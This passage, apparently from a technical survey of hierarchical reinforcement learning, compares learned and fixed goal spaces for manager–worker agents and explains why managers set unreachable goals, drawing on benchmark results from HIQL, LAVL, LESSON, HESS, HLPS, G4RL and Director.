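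| Task | Full-state goals | Code from the value function | Code from the worker | No hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 27 | 26 | 42 | 69 |
| Three cubes | 23 | 16 | 41 | 30 |
| Four cubes | – | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Scene with everyday objects | – | 56 | 78 | 54 |
| Cubes, from images | – | 5 | 53 | 13 |
| Scene, from images | – | 23 | 53 | 36 |

With three cubes, the value-based code did worse than full-state goals, while the code from the worker did much better than either. On that task, whether a latent goal space helped depended on how the encoder learned. With two cubes, a method without a hierarchy still beat every hierarchical version by a wide margin, so a better code did not recover all the performance lost by using a hierarchy.

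The gains were smaller on datasets with noisy, less efficient behaviour, for example from 25% to 29% with two cubes. The theory assumes that the recorded actions come from an optimal policy, and giving better actions more weight only approximates this.

A code that preserves information for the worker could still be hard for the manager to predict. With three cubes, an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the whole goal, reached only 24% success, about the same as full-state goals. In the same setting, the manager predicted the worker-based code with a lower squared error than the value-based code (0.45 versus 0.66). This is weaker evidence than the success rates because squared error also depends on the scale of the code.

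An encoder can also learn from a Q-function, which has to distinguish good actions from bad ones. In four runs, the resulting code matched the worker-based one with two cubes, at 42%, and came fairly close with three, at 32% against 41%. The advantage therefore seems to come from including actions in the encoder's training, whether through the worker or a Q-function.

### Describing a goal by its distance from everywhere

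An agent needs to know a goal's distance from more than one place to work out which way to go. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by the number of steps needed to reach it from each state. In a corridor of four squares, the third square becomes (2, 1, 0, 1). A worker in the second square can see that the goal is two steps from the first square and zero from the third, so it moves to the third.

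Park and colleagues prove that this description always contains enough information to choose the best action. The description also ignores irrelevant detail in observations. If two camera images show the same situation under different lighting, any given state is equally far from both, so they receive the same description. Hyeon and colleagues' result that goal-only codes must keep every detail does not apply here, because Park and colleagues' proof counts any image of the target situation as success.

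Listing every distance is impractical in a large environment. The working version instead trains one encoder for states and another for goals so that the inner product of their codes approximates the value. A separately trained policy then takes the goal's code as input.

With the learning algorithm that did best overall of the three tested, the average success rate across 13 OGBench tasks with state variables was 34% with the original goals and 41% with dual goals. The four other learned representations that explicitly modelled time or compressed the goal averaged between 9% and 35%. The largest gains were on robot-arm tasks, including a rise from 35% to 60% with two cubes. The original goals did better on some tasks, such as dribbling a football, where they reached 47% against 31% for dual goals.

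With images, dual goals were best or tied for best on five of seven tasks. On the other two, both button puzzles, every learned representation scored zero, while raw images reached 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues traced this to how the network combined its inputs. A policy with a raw goal image can stack it on the current image and compare them pixel by pixel, whereas a separate goal encoder must compress the goal first. When they made the raw-goal policy process the two images separately, it also scored zero. This supports giving the encoder the current state too, despite the risk of merging goals that need different actions.

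How a goal space arranges information matters, as well as what information it keeps. In a small "Lights Out" puzzle, Park and colleagues described each board by its exact distances from 64 random boards. Every board had a unique description, so the descriptions lost no information, yet the agent learned faster and solved the puzzle more often with them.

None of these experiments used a manager. They show that dual goals help a policy act on a goal it receives, but not that a manager could learn to produce them.

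### Aligning the codes of states and goals

The geometry of the raw state can also distort the value function. In a maze, two points on either side of a wall may be a metre apart in a straight line but a hundred steps apart by the shortest path. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary network gave such points similar values. A manager that learns from these values may choose goals that look close to the target but don't help the worker reach it.

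LAVL uses separate encoders for states and goals and defines the value as the negative of the straight-line distance between the two codes. Points on opposite sides of a wall can then have distant codes. Because the encoders differ, a trip and its return can have different lengths. An extra term in the training objective discourages sudden jumps in value between neighbouring states.

LAVL keeps HIQL's two policies but returns to goals that depend only on the goal state. It was best or tied for best on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets, with eight runs each. The table gives success rates in percent. GCIVL learns values as HIQL does but has no hierarchy, and OTA is a variant of HIQL that trains the manager's value function over longer stretches.

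| Task | GCIVL | HIQL | OTA | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes | 48 | 87 | 89 | 94 |
| Large mazes | 16 | 51 | 78 | 85 |
| Giant mazes | 0 | 21 | 68 | 85 |
| One cube | 53 | 15 | 9 | 83 |
| Two cubes | 36 | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Scene with everyday objects | 42 | 38 | 30 | 88 |

HIQL's hierarchy greatly improved performance in the mazes but greatly reduced it on tasks with one or two cubes. The reduction fits Hyeon and colleagues' finding that HIQL's value-based code gives the worker too little information to handle cubes. LAVL did better than GCIVL on both kinds of task.

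When Kang and colleagues kept HIQL's worker and goal code but changed the value function that trains its manager, success on two maze datasets rose from nearly zero to over 80%. Most of HIQL's shortfall in those mazes therefore came from poor guidance for the manager, not from information missing in the goal code. The complete LAVL system did better still, which suggests that the worker improved too.

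Three variants kept LAVL's goal-only code but replaced its value function with other designs based on distances. All three did about as well as LAVL in a giant ant maze, but they scored below 20% on the scene task, where LAVL scored 88%. The goal-only code was therefore not enough by itself to do well on this robot-arm task.

These results don't show whether LAVL's goal code is better than one trained with the worker. Hyeon and colleagues trained on 100 million recorded steps per task. Their version of HIQL with the value-based code reached 26% with two cubes, compared with 6% for HIQL in Kang and colleagues' tests.

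## Which methods learn a goal space that works in practice?

HIQL and LAVL learn from fixed recordings, so their training data stays the same while the agent improves. When an agent learns its goal space while exploring, the encoder can train only on places the worker has reached, and the worker's reward depends on the encoder. Several online methods now handle this circular dependence well enough to match or beat floor coordinates as a goal space in simulated mazes. They differ mainly in what trains the encoder and how they limit its drift.

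### LESSON: goals that change slowly

*Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced LESSON, which learns features that change slowly. A robot's position changes gradually, while its joint angles and noisy sensor readings can change a lot from one step to the next. The manager acts only every 20 or 50 steps in the ant tasks, so slow features suit its timescale better.

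LESSON's encoder *f* turns each state into two numbers. Its training loss compares three states from the same stretch of experience:

‖ *f*(*s*ₜ) − *f*(*s*ₜ₊₁) ‖² + max( 0, *m* − ‖ *f*(*s*ₜ) − *f*(*s*ₜ₊*c*) ‖² ).

The first term pulls the codes of consecutive states together. The second pushes apart the codes of states one goal interval apart, until their squared distance reaches the margin *m*. Suppose the code is a single number, *m* is 1 and *c* is 10:

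| What the code records | Change in one step | Change in ten steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every state has the same code | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| A joint angle that swings out and back | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 |
| Position along a corridor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 + 0 = 0.01 |

The first term excludes the swinging joint, and the second prevents the encoder from collapsing to a constant. However, the loss does not measure whether the worker can control a feature, so a clock that advanced by 0.1 per step would score as well as position.

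Li and colleagues also prove that slow features are the best choice for exploration under simplified conditions, including random goals, a perfect worker and independent features. Suppose random behaviour changes a feature by between −1 and 1 unit per goal interval, with every value equally likely, so the variance of the change is 1/3. If the manager instead picks random goals between −10 and 10, a perfect worker usually moves the full 1 unit in one direction, and the variance rises to about 0.93. Fast features already vary widely without goals, so using one of the few goal dimensions on them helps exploration less.

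In tests with ten runs per method, LESSON reached 100% success in the ant maze after 1.5 million steps, more than twice as fast as the contrastive encoder of Nachum and colleagues. On Ant Push, the learned space closely resembled a map of *x* and *y*. Starting from the trained encoder and worker also sped up learning in a different maze.

LESSON does little to limit drift. The encoder and the worker both update at every step, so the worker's reward changes gradually. The manager updates less often. Freezing the encoder would remove the drift, but performance suffered when Li and colleagues froze it at any of four points in the first million steps of Ant Push with images. An encoder frozen early has trained on only a small part of the maze.

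### HESS: keeping the learned parts still

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, kept LESSON's type of loss and added a penalty on drift. Their system, HESS, compares each state's new code with its code before the update:

λ(*s*) ‖ *f*(*s*) − *f*old(*s*) ‖.

The weight λ is positive only for states whose codes already fit the training loss well, and zero for the rest. In the earlier example, an encoder moved the code for the square by the exit from (0.3, −0.8) to (0.5, 0.1), a distance of about 0.92. HESS would penalise that move if the square's code already fit the loss well, but it would let the code for a newly discovered room change freely. HESS also trains more often on states whose codes fit poorly, and updates the encoder only once every few episodes, so the goal space stays fixed in between.

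A stable space makes it easier to count how often the agent has visited each place. HESS divides the latent space into cells and favours goals in cells with few visits. These counts can still mislead, because the encoder may move a familiar place into an empty cell and make it look new. HESS therefore also measures how far the worker gets when the manager sends it beyond a known place.

Suppose the agent's code is (0, 0) and the manager selects a visited state at (3, 4). HESS extends the goal by, say, 5 units in the same direction, to (6, 8). If the worker usually ends near (5.4, 7.2), it misses by only 1 unit, so the direction is promising. If a wall stops it at (3, 4), it misses by 5 units. The exploration rule combines the size of the miss with the visit counts, and HESS uses the rule less often as training goes on.

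### HLPS: smoothing the codes

*Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed HLPS, which treats the encoder's output as a noisy measurement of the true code. HLPS estimates the true code with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, on the assumption that similar states have similar codes.

Suppose the encoder gives two similar states the codes 1 and 0. If the model assumes that the true codes have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that the noise has a variance of 0.2, it estimates the true codes as 0.7 and 0.2. Smoothing reduces the gap from 1 to 0.5. Other states would have much less effect on the estimate for a state with no close neighbours.

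Like LESSON's, HLPS's training loss pulls consecutive states together and pushes apart states separated by one goal interval, but it needs no margin. The smoothing layer has only three learned settings: the noise level, the overall scale and how quickly similarity falls with distance. HLPS updates them once every 100 steps at a very low learning rate, which helps keep the space steady. While the agent acts, a running estimate combines each new code with the previous ones, so a state's code depends slightly on the route the agent took to it.

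Wang and colleagues plotted the latent space during training on a noisy version of Ant Fall. HLPS's space changed little after five million steps, while the LESSON and HESS spaces kept shifting. The paper's ablation leaves the cause less clear because it added the Gaussian process and a LESSON-like loss at the same time. Together, these greatly improved a stripped-down version of HLPS. Replacing the LESSON-like loss with HLPS's own loss then improved performance slightly.

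### Learned codes against floor coordinates

Wang and colleagues also compared the three encoders with fixed goal spaces in environments without added noise. Each method ran ten times for five million steps with a distance reward. HRAC is the adjacency-constraint method mentioned earlier, which extends HIRO and uses chosen coordinates. The table gives success rates in percent:

| System | Goal space | Ant Maze | Larger maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
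|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLPS | Learned | 96 | 93 | 90 | 74 |
| HESS | Learned | 91 | 85 | 80 | 56 |
| LESSON | Learned | 89 | 74 | 74 | 54 |
| HRAC | Fixed | 90 | 83 | 1 | 45 |
| Basic hierarchy | *x*,*y* position | 64 | 56 | 70 | 28 |
| HIRO | Fixed | 71 | 57 | 0 | 13 |

The learned spaces did at least as well as *x*,*y* position on every task. In 2018, by contrast, the encoder inside HIRO scored zero on all three navigation tasks that Nachum and colleagues tested. LESSON's 25-point lead over *x*,*y* in the smaller maze is surprising because its learned space can closely resemble those coordinates. The scale of the goals may explain part of this lead. LESSON's margin adjusts the size of the space to how far the ant moves in one goal interval, while a designer sets the ranges of a fixed space.

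The training method also matters as much as the goal space. HRAC beat the basic *x*,*y* hierarchy by 26 points in the smaller maze but almost completely failed on Ant Push, where the basic hierarchy reached 70%. No single row therefore represents the results of chosen coordinates in general.

HIRO's scores are especially hard to interpret. It reached 92% on Ant Push in its original tests, but Wang and colleagues trained it for half as long and required it to finish within 1.5 units of the target instead of 5. Their result shows that HIRO learned more slowly or less precisely under these conditions, not that raw-state goals cannot solve the task.

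### G4RL: correcting distances with a graph

Floor coordinates can mislead a worker when a wall stands between it and the goal. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with G4RL, which can be added to an existing manager–worker system. G4RL stores up to 200 visited states as nodes in a graph and counts how often the agent moves between each pair.

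An encoder gives each node a code and is trained so that the inner product of two nodes' codes matches the number of moves between them, divided by the highest count for any pair in the graph. If the busiest pair has 50 moves and another pair has 10, the second pair's target is 0.2. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have no direct moves between them, so their target is 0. The encoder can also assign codes to states outside the graph.

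G4RL keeps the existing goal space. The manager sets goals as before, and the worker still earns reward for approaching them. Both also receive a small bonus, weighted at 0.1, based on the inner product of the codes of the current state and the goal. The bonus encourages the manager to choose goals that are well connected to the agent's position and the worker to move to places that are well connected to the goal.

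G4RL updates its encoder only after enough of the graph has changed, to avoid training repeatedly on nearly the same data. With the published settings, it makes one update for about every 40 replaced nodes or 8,000 new moves between existing nodes. This limits how often the codes shift, but no term in the loss keeps them from shifting.

Zhang and colleagues added G4RL to HIRO, HRAC, HESS and HLPS and ran each version 20 times. In their learning curves, the versions with G4RL learned faster and reached better final performance in every tested combination, including tasks with image observations. The gains for HIRO and HRAC suggest that chosen coordinates work better with a learned measure of connectivity. In the ablations, the manager's bonus helped more than the worker's, particularly when the task reward was sparse.

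These improvements still rely on human choices. In the tasks without images, Zhang and colleagues selected the variables that describe each node, such as coordinates and joint angles. The graph also treats every move as reversible. An ant can't undo pushing a block into a chasm, but G4RL still helped on such tasks. The full method roughly doubled the running time, but comparing states with the graph only every five or ten steps reduced it substantially, with little loss in success.

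### Director: choosing goals inside a world model

Director uses the encoder from its world model, whereas the methods above train one specifically for goals. The world model has 1,024-number latent states and learns to reconstruct the current image, predict the reward and predict the next latent state. These tasks give the encoder a rich training signal even before the agent receives any task reward.

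A second network, the goal autoencoder, supplies the manager's short codes. It converts a latent state into an eight-by-eight table of scores and samples one option from each row, producing a code of 64 entries in which eight are 1 and the rest are 0. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the latent state from the code and encourages the network to use all the available codes. Hafner and colleagues used several small choices instead of one large one because a single list would need roughly one entry per state, and the manager could not apply what it learned about one entry to similar ones.

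The manager picks a new code every eight steps, but a goal may be much further than eight steps away. The worker's critic estimates the reward beyond the eighth step as if the goal stayed the same, so the worker can learn to approach distant goals.

Director does not explicitly penalize drift in the goal space. Its policies train only on fresh sequences from the world model, so they do not rely on old goals or rewards. The worker also receives the decoded goal instead of the code, so its input hardly changes if the autoencoder starts using a different code for the same state. The manager still has to adapt to changes in the codes.

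### Why the manager gets a bonus for exploring

The worker is best at reaching familiar states because it has practised reaching them most. The agent could keep returning to these states without an incentive to go elsewhere. Director therefore rewards the manager for reaching states that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The autoencoder trains on past experience, so its errors tend to be largest for rare states.

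Director trains its manager on the task reward, with a weight of 1, and an exploration bonus, with a weight of 0.1, after scaling both to a similar size. The worker receives neither. In the ant maze, Director succeeded only with the manager's bonus, and giving the worker a bonus too made the leg movements too chaotic. The bonus made little difference on standard tasks with shorter horizons. A hierarchy with a good goal space can therefore still fail if its manager isn't rewarded for exploring.

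### The max-cosine reward

Director's worker earns reward when its latent state *s* resembles the goal *g*. Ordinary cosine similarity would measure only the angle between them, which would leave a shortcut near the origin of the latent space, where a tiny movement can point the state in any direction.

If the state is (0.1, 0) and the goal is (0, 10), the cosine between them is 0. If the worker then moves the state to (0, 0.1), the cosine rises to 1, the highest possible reward, although the state is still 9.9 units from the goal. A worker could stay near the origin and earn the highest reward for every new goal this way.

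Director instead uses the *max-cosine* reward:

*r* = ( *g* / *m* ) · ( *s* / *m* ), where *m* = max( ‖*g*‖, ‖*s*‖ ).

This equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the shorter vector's length to the longer one's, so the worker has to match both the direction and the length of the goal. In the example, the reward is 0.01 at (0, 0.1), reaches 1 at (0, 10), and falls to 0.5 if the worker overshoots to (0, 20).

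Hafner and colleagues compared this reward with two other versions of the inner product and with the negative straight-line distance. All three inner products worked well across tasks, while the straight-line distance did much worse. They did not include the ordinary cosine, so the comparison does not directly show how much closing the shortcut helped.

They argue that the distance reward is weak because, unlike an inner product, it doesn't let a goal ignore some dimensions by setting them to zero. This explanation fits the two other inner products better than it fits max-cosine. With a goal of (1, 0) and a state of (1, 5), the plain inner product is 1, but the max-cosine reward is about 0.04 because the second dimension makes the state vector longer. Other properties of inner products may therefore matter.

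### Mazes seen from the robot's own camera

Director's main test used four ant mazes of increasing size. The agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image from a camera on the robot and readings from the robot's body. It earned reward only while touching the target. The walls had different colours to help the agent recognise where it was. Each episode lasted 3,000 steps, or one minute of simulated time.

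Hafner and colleagues compared Director with two agents that use a similar world model but have no hierarchy. Dreamer, in its second version, learns from the task reward. Plan2Explore adds a bonus for reaching situations where several predictive models disagree. Over five runs, the results were:

| Agent | Smallest maze | Three larger mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Succeeded | Failed |
| Plan2Explore | Some early progress | Failed |
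| Director | Succeeded | Succeeded in all three |

Plan2Explore often flipped the robot over because its exploration produced erratic leg movements. Its failure suggests an exploration bonus alone was not enough, though its bonus also differed from Director's. In a simpler test, the agent had to move an on-screen square to coloured pads in the right order. Plan2Explore struggled with five pads and failed with six, while Director learned both.

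With the same settings, Director also learned many other tasks, including Atari games and robot control, even though its worker received no task reward. When the worker did receive the task reward, Director closed the remaining gap to Dreamer, and its median score across 55 Atari games was higher than Dreamer's. Director took about 20% longer to train than Dreamer.

The short codes mattered most when rewards were sparse. A manager that chose all 1,024 numbers directly did surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with sparser rewards. This supports Hafner and colleagues' decision to give the manager a smaller set of choices.

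These tests show that Director can solve mazes without the robot's coordinates. None of them compares latent goals with *x*,*y* goals, so they don't show whether Director would beat the same hierarchy using those coordinates as goals. Hafner and colleagues leave the question of why Director performs well to future research.

### What came after Director

Some later work has kept Director's worker and changed how the manager finds goals. *DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) uses the max-cosine reward but trains the manager to repeatedly split a journey in two until every part is short enough for the worker. In a 25-room maze where the agent receives an image of its destination, DHP succeeded in 99% of attempts, compared with 82% for the best earlier method in the comparison. DHP's average path was also shorter, at 71 steps against 158.

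The comparison did not include Director, so it does not show how much the new manager helped. A separate experiment tested a bonus that, like Director's, rewards poorly reconstructed states. With this bonus, the agent tended to find an unfamiliar state and stay near it. Rewarding unfamiliar path segments worked better, especially when the exploring manager could remember earlier states.

Adding more levels to the world model has not always helped. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate world model at each level, with the higher one predicting several steps at a time. Their system did not beat standard methods on final returns. The higher-level agent found unusual abstract actions for which the model wrongly predicted high rewards. Director avoids this weakness because its world model takes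 only the worker's ordinary actions as input.

Schiewer and colleagues also found that, in simpler environments, workers learned slightly faster when the reward compared reconstructed observations rather than the latent states themselves. They suggest that similar situations may not be close together in a large latent space, since the world model's training does not require this.

Several systems from 2026 search for goals instead of training a manager policy to choose them. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a high-level planner searches for a sequence of long actions whose predicted result is close to the encoding of a target image. The latent states predicted along the way become goals for a low-level planner. *Orbis 2* (2026), a paper on world models for driving, cites another group's work, in which two levels of prediction in a shared latent space substantially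 improved success over models with one level.

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) describes ID-WM, which generates visual goals with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data. The planner searches over the noise, which keeps the generated goals close to those the model learned to produce. ID-WM outperformed the baselines in the paper's tests, but this search makes it slower to act than a trained policy. Planning also takes more computation as the state space gains dimensions, so compact representations remain useful.

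### Where chosen coordinates remain competitive

Learned spaces have the clearest advantage when the agent's position coordinates are missing. Wang and colleagues replaced the ant's *x* and *y* readings with a 5-by-5-pixel overhead image and added noise to the ant's movement. After ten million steps, HLPS succeeded in 57% to 87% of attempts across eight combinations of task and reward. HRAC succeeded in 28% of attempts on one combination and at most 1% on the other seven. This comparison measures the effect of removing the coordinates more than the quality of HRAC's goals when it has them.

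When the coordinates were available, the simpler encoders had little or no advantage in ordinary mazes. In the ant maze with noisy movement and a sparse reward, HRAC reached 83%, HESS 84% and LESSON 77%. HLPS did better, at 93%. In a larger four-room maze, HRAC reached 76% and LESSON 77%.

Robot arms are a harder test for learned spaces. With a sparse reward and five million training steps, HLPS succeeded in 62% of attempts at moving a gripper to a target and 54% at pushing an object there. HESS succeeded in 48% and 21%, and LESSON in only 6% and 1%. Wang and colleagues did not report scores for chosen coordinates on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the learned goal space. The gripper's position would be an obvious goal space for the first task, while the second would also need the object's position.

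Researchers also continue to improve systems with fixed goal spaces. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) builds on HRAC and keeps its relative state-space goals, but adds a reward that favours goals with predictable outcomes. Fixed goal spaces remain practical when a simulator or positioning system already supplies the right variables.

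## Why do managers ask for goals the worker cannot reach?

Managers can set goals that their workers cannot reach, in both learned and fixed goal spaces. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists impossible goals as a practical difficulty of goal-setting hierarchies in general. This sometimes happens because the goal space itself contains impossible goals, but often because the manager's training encourages it to choose them or does not discourage it.

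A goal can be impossible for every worker or only for the current one. No worker can stand inside a wall, but an ideal worker, which makes the best possible use of the robot's body, might reach the end of a corridor in time when the current worker would fall over halfway. The hindsight records that Levy and colleagues introduced don't distinguish these cases because they show only where the worker ended up. Srivastava and Jerath add that some reachable goals are unreliable. For example, a worker may be able to get through a narrow doorway, but less often than it reaches a nearby hallway junction.

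### Goals that match no possible state

In their second 2018 paper, Nachum and colleagues define the goal space as every list of *d* numbers, even if the goal map *f* never produces some of them. Suppose *f* sends every state to a point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The manager can still output the goal (2, 0), but no state maps to a point closer than (1, 0), which is 1 unit away.

If the worker's reward is the negative distance to its goal, an unreachable goal can still guide it. Given the goal (2, 0), the worker learns to go to (1, 0), the nearest point on the circle, and it would do the same for (5, 0). The goal (0, 0) doesn't guide the worker, because every point on the circle is equally far from it. With an all-or-nothing reward, as in hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), none of these goals guides the worker, because it earns −1 at every step whatever it does.

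Raw-state goals have the same problem. Nachum and colleagues let HIRO's manager request a move of up to 10 units along each floor axis. In their maze, the ant starts at (0, 0), at the closed western end of a corridor 8 units wide. From there, the manager can request any position in a 20-by-20 square, but the corridor covers only 14 by 8 units of it, so about 72% of those positions are inside walls.

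HIRO's manager can also request impossible poses. The simulator describes the torso's orientation with a quaternion, a list of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. An unrotated torso is (1, 0, 0, 0). If the manager requests a change of +1 in all four numbers, the goal becomes (2, 1, 1, 1). This list has a length of about 2.65, so it is at least about 1.65 away from every real orientation. This is the same problem as in the circle example, but in four dimensions and with variables taken straight from the simulator.

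Keeping goals close to real states does not guarantee that the worker can reach them, because a valid state may still be too far away. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals* (2021) introduced RIS, which uses a high-level policy's goals to guide the training of a single policy and constrains those goals to stay within the distribution of valid states. In *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (2024), Luo, Ji and colleagues plotted the goals and paths of several systems on ant tasks and found that RIS could still produce goals the agent failed to follow.

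Luo and colleagues measure reachability by dividing the distance left at the end of the goal interval by the distance at the start, so lower scores are better. A goal that starts 10 units away and ends 3 away scores 0.3, while one that starts 5 away and ends 2 away scores 0.4. An impossible goal can still score well. On the circle, a worker that moves from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) in pursuit of (2, 0) reduces the distance from 3 to 1, so the goal scores about 0.33 even though it is off the circle and no worker could reach it.

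### Distant goals missing from the critic's data

Even an ordinary state can cause trouble as a goal if the manager's critic has no data about it. HAC's manager can choose any state as a goal, but its hindsight records contain only states that the level below reached within its limit of *H* actions. In the toy example from Levy and colleagues, *H* is 5 and the flag is more than five actions from state *s*₂, so no hindsight record can show what happens when the manager asks for the flag from *s*₂.

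The critic is a neural network, so it outputs a value for that choice anyway, based on what it learned from other choices. If this value is higher than the values of nearby goals, training shifts the manager towards choosing the flag as a goal. The worker has never practised such a long trip and may behave erratically.

The hindsight records may even encourage this mistake. In them, the robot always reaches the state recorded as the manager's choice. When that state is also the final target, the record shows a success and a reward of 0. A network could generalise from these records that setting the final target as the worker's goal always works, even when the robot is on the other side of a maze.

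In environments with few states, Levy and colleagues avoid the problem by storing values in a table and starting them all very low. Each goal then keeps a low value until the worker reaches it. This is harder with a neural network, because an update that raises the value of a nearby goal can also raise the values of distant ones.

### How subgoal testing works

For the neural-network version, Levy and colleagues added *subgoal testing*. In their experiments, HAC tests each goal the manager chooses with a probability of 0.3. During a test, the levels below follow their current policies without their usual random exploration noise. If they miss the goal, HAC stores an extra record that gives the manager a reward of −*H* for choosing it.

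Suppose the toy robot is in *s*₂, the manager asks for the distant state *g*₂, and the robot gets only as far as *s*₃. The test record gives a reward of −5 for choosing *g*₂ in *s*₂. Its discount is 0, so the critic learns from the penalty alone and ignores what happens afterwards. HAC also stores its usual hindsight record for *s*₃.

The effect on a goal's estimated value depends on who could reach it:

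- If even an ideal worker would need more than *H* actions, penalties are the only records for that goal, and its value falls towards −*H*.
- If the present worker can reach it, testing has little or no effect.
- If an ideal worker could reach it but the present one can't, the value becomes a weighted average of the penalty and the value from hindsight records.

In the last case, hindsight records usually far outnumber penalties. Suppose *H* is 10, the hindsight records imply a value of −3, and one record in ten is a penalty. The average is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−10), or −3.7. The lower value slightly favors routes the worker can already follow, but the manager can still plan for skills the worker hasn't learned yet.

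Testing also tends to cover the goals whose values most need correcting, because the manager is likely to choose a distant goal that the critic overrates, and HAC will eventually test it. But the goal space may contain many other overrated goals, and the manager could move from one to the next. Gürtler and colleagues, who adopted subgoal testing for their timed goals, therefore choose 5% of goals at random from the whole goal space. This helps put penalties for all the infeasible regions into the replay buffer.

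### What happened without testing

Levy and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives, using three-level agents. Without testing, the higher levels always learned to set goals that the level below could not reach within *H* actions. The critic gave these goals high values, probably because no record showed that they were bad. This is the most direct evidence that missing data causes managers to set unreachable goals, since the agents differed only in their use of testing.

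The other alternative penalised every missed goal, even when the lower levels were adding exploration noise. It also did much worse than HAC's method. Levy and colleagues suggest that it gave the managers an incentive to choose very close goals, because noise makes distant goals easier to miss. Choosing closer goals meant learning longer sequences of them.

### Why relabelling leaves misses unpunished

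Relabelling explains why a manager can keep setting the same unreachable goal without learning from it. Suppose HIRO's ant starts at (0, 0) in the maze and the manager sets the goal (0, 10), which is inside the northern wall. The ant walks north until the wall stops it at about (0, 3). If HIRO relabels the goal as (0, 3), the stored record no longer contains (0, 10), so the manager learns nothing about that goal from the failure. HIRO may instead keep the original goal if it best explains the ant's actions, but the stored reward is still the task reward, with no penalty for missing the goal.

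*Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents HIRO's relabelling as a way to address impossible goals. Relabelling makes old records consistent with what the worker did, but it doesn't discourage the manager from setting such goals again. *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (2022) argues that relabelling does not help the manager adapt efficiently to a changing worker and that the manager keeps producing incompatible goals. Gürtler and colleagues similarly argue that HAC's hindsight actions hide the worker's limits, so without tests the manager may learn to choose infeasible goals.

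In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found further evidence in systems that plan routes over a graph of positions. When such a system relabels the manager's experience, it treats every state along a failed route as though the manager had set it as a goal. They argue that the manager then repeats ineffective goals and spreads the credit for any eventual success over too many decisions.

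One manager–worker system records failures explicitly. On a task in which an ant has to collect two keys before going to the final target, the agent failed to learn when ordinary hindsight relabelling replaced the failure records. It also failed when a standard replay buffer replaced the one that recorded failures. Leaving out hindsight relabelling was therefore not enough, and the manager seems to have needed clear evidence of which goals had failed. This result comes from one task, and the full method also ends the episode after a missed goal, so the records may not account for the whole difference.

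### Unreachable goals that work

Asking for an unreachable goal can also be the best choice for a manager that receives only the task reward, as HIRO's does. Suppose the task rewards movement to the east. The present worker covers three quarters of the distance the manager requests, up to a limit of 4 units per goal interval:

| Distance requested | Distance covered | Distance still left |
|---|---|---|
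| 4 units | 3 units | 1 unit |
| 8 units | 4 units | 4 units |

The manager gets more reward by setting a goal 8 units away, although the worker can never cover that distance in time. The goal serves as a signal that makes the worker run as far as it can, which fits Nachum and colleagues' idea of goals as labels for behaviours.

In the plots by Luo and colleagues, HIRO's manager set distant goals. They interpret these goals as necessary to guide the worker, and they found that HIRO explored less efficiently. The plots alone can't show whether the distant goals were useful signals or mistakes by the critic. Comparing the critic's estimate for a goal with the return the agent then earns would help to distinguish the two, because a high estimate would be accurate if the goal were a useful signal. In the HAC ablation, the managers gave high values to unrealistic goals and the agents performed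 poorly, which suggests that the critic was wrong.

A signal can also stop working as the worker changes. If the worker learns to cover the full 4 units when asked for 4, the exaggerated request no longer helps. If the task later requires the ant to stop after exactly 4 units, the request for 8 becomes harmful because the worker will keep running. HAC largely rules out such signals because its tests penalise a missed goal even if the movement was useful.

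### Directions the agent has never tried

In feudal networks, the manager's update can also produce unreachable goals. When the advantage is negative, the update turns the goal away from the direction in which the latent state moved, whether or not the agent can move in the new direction.

In the earlier example, a goal of (1, 0) turned downwards after a move in the direction (0.6, 0.8) had a negative advantage. If this kept happening, the goal would pass (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to the movement, and approach (−0.6, −0.8), which is directly opposite. The agent may never have moved that way. A positive advantage is safer because it turns the goal towards a direction in which the latent state has moved.

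In practice the goal would rarely reverse direction completely, because the worker's behaviour changes as the goal changes, and the critic learns to expect poor returns, which brings the advantage back towards zero. Vezhnevets and colleagues do not report how often their manager chose directions the worker could not follow.

Some directions in the latent space are also impossible from some states, because the last layer of the encoder replaces negative numbers with zero and so no entry in the latent state can be negative. If the latent state is (0, 2), a goal of (−1, 0) would require the first number to fall below zero, so the best cosine the worker can get is 0. From (3, 2), the worker could follow the same goal. The manager also outputs a random goal at a small fraction of steps to encourage exploration, and some of these goals may point in impossible directions.

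### How the causes differ between raw and latent goals

Most of these causes come from how the manager learns, so they can affect either kind of goal space.

| Cause | Raw-state goals | Latent goals |
|---|---|---|
| No state matches the goal | Walls and impossible poses within the allowed ranges | Points the encoder never produces |
| The critic lacks data on distant goals | Demonstrated in HAC | Possible, and encoder drift can make existing data outdated |
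| Relabelling hides misses | HIRO, and HAC without tests | Possible in any latent system that relabels goals |
| The goal works as a signal | Possible when the manager receives only the task reward | Possible under the same condition |
| A negative advantage produces an untried direction | Only if a system applies the feudal update to raw directions | Feudal networks |

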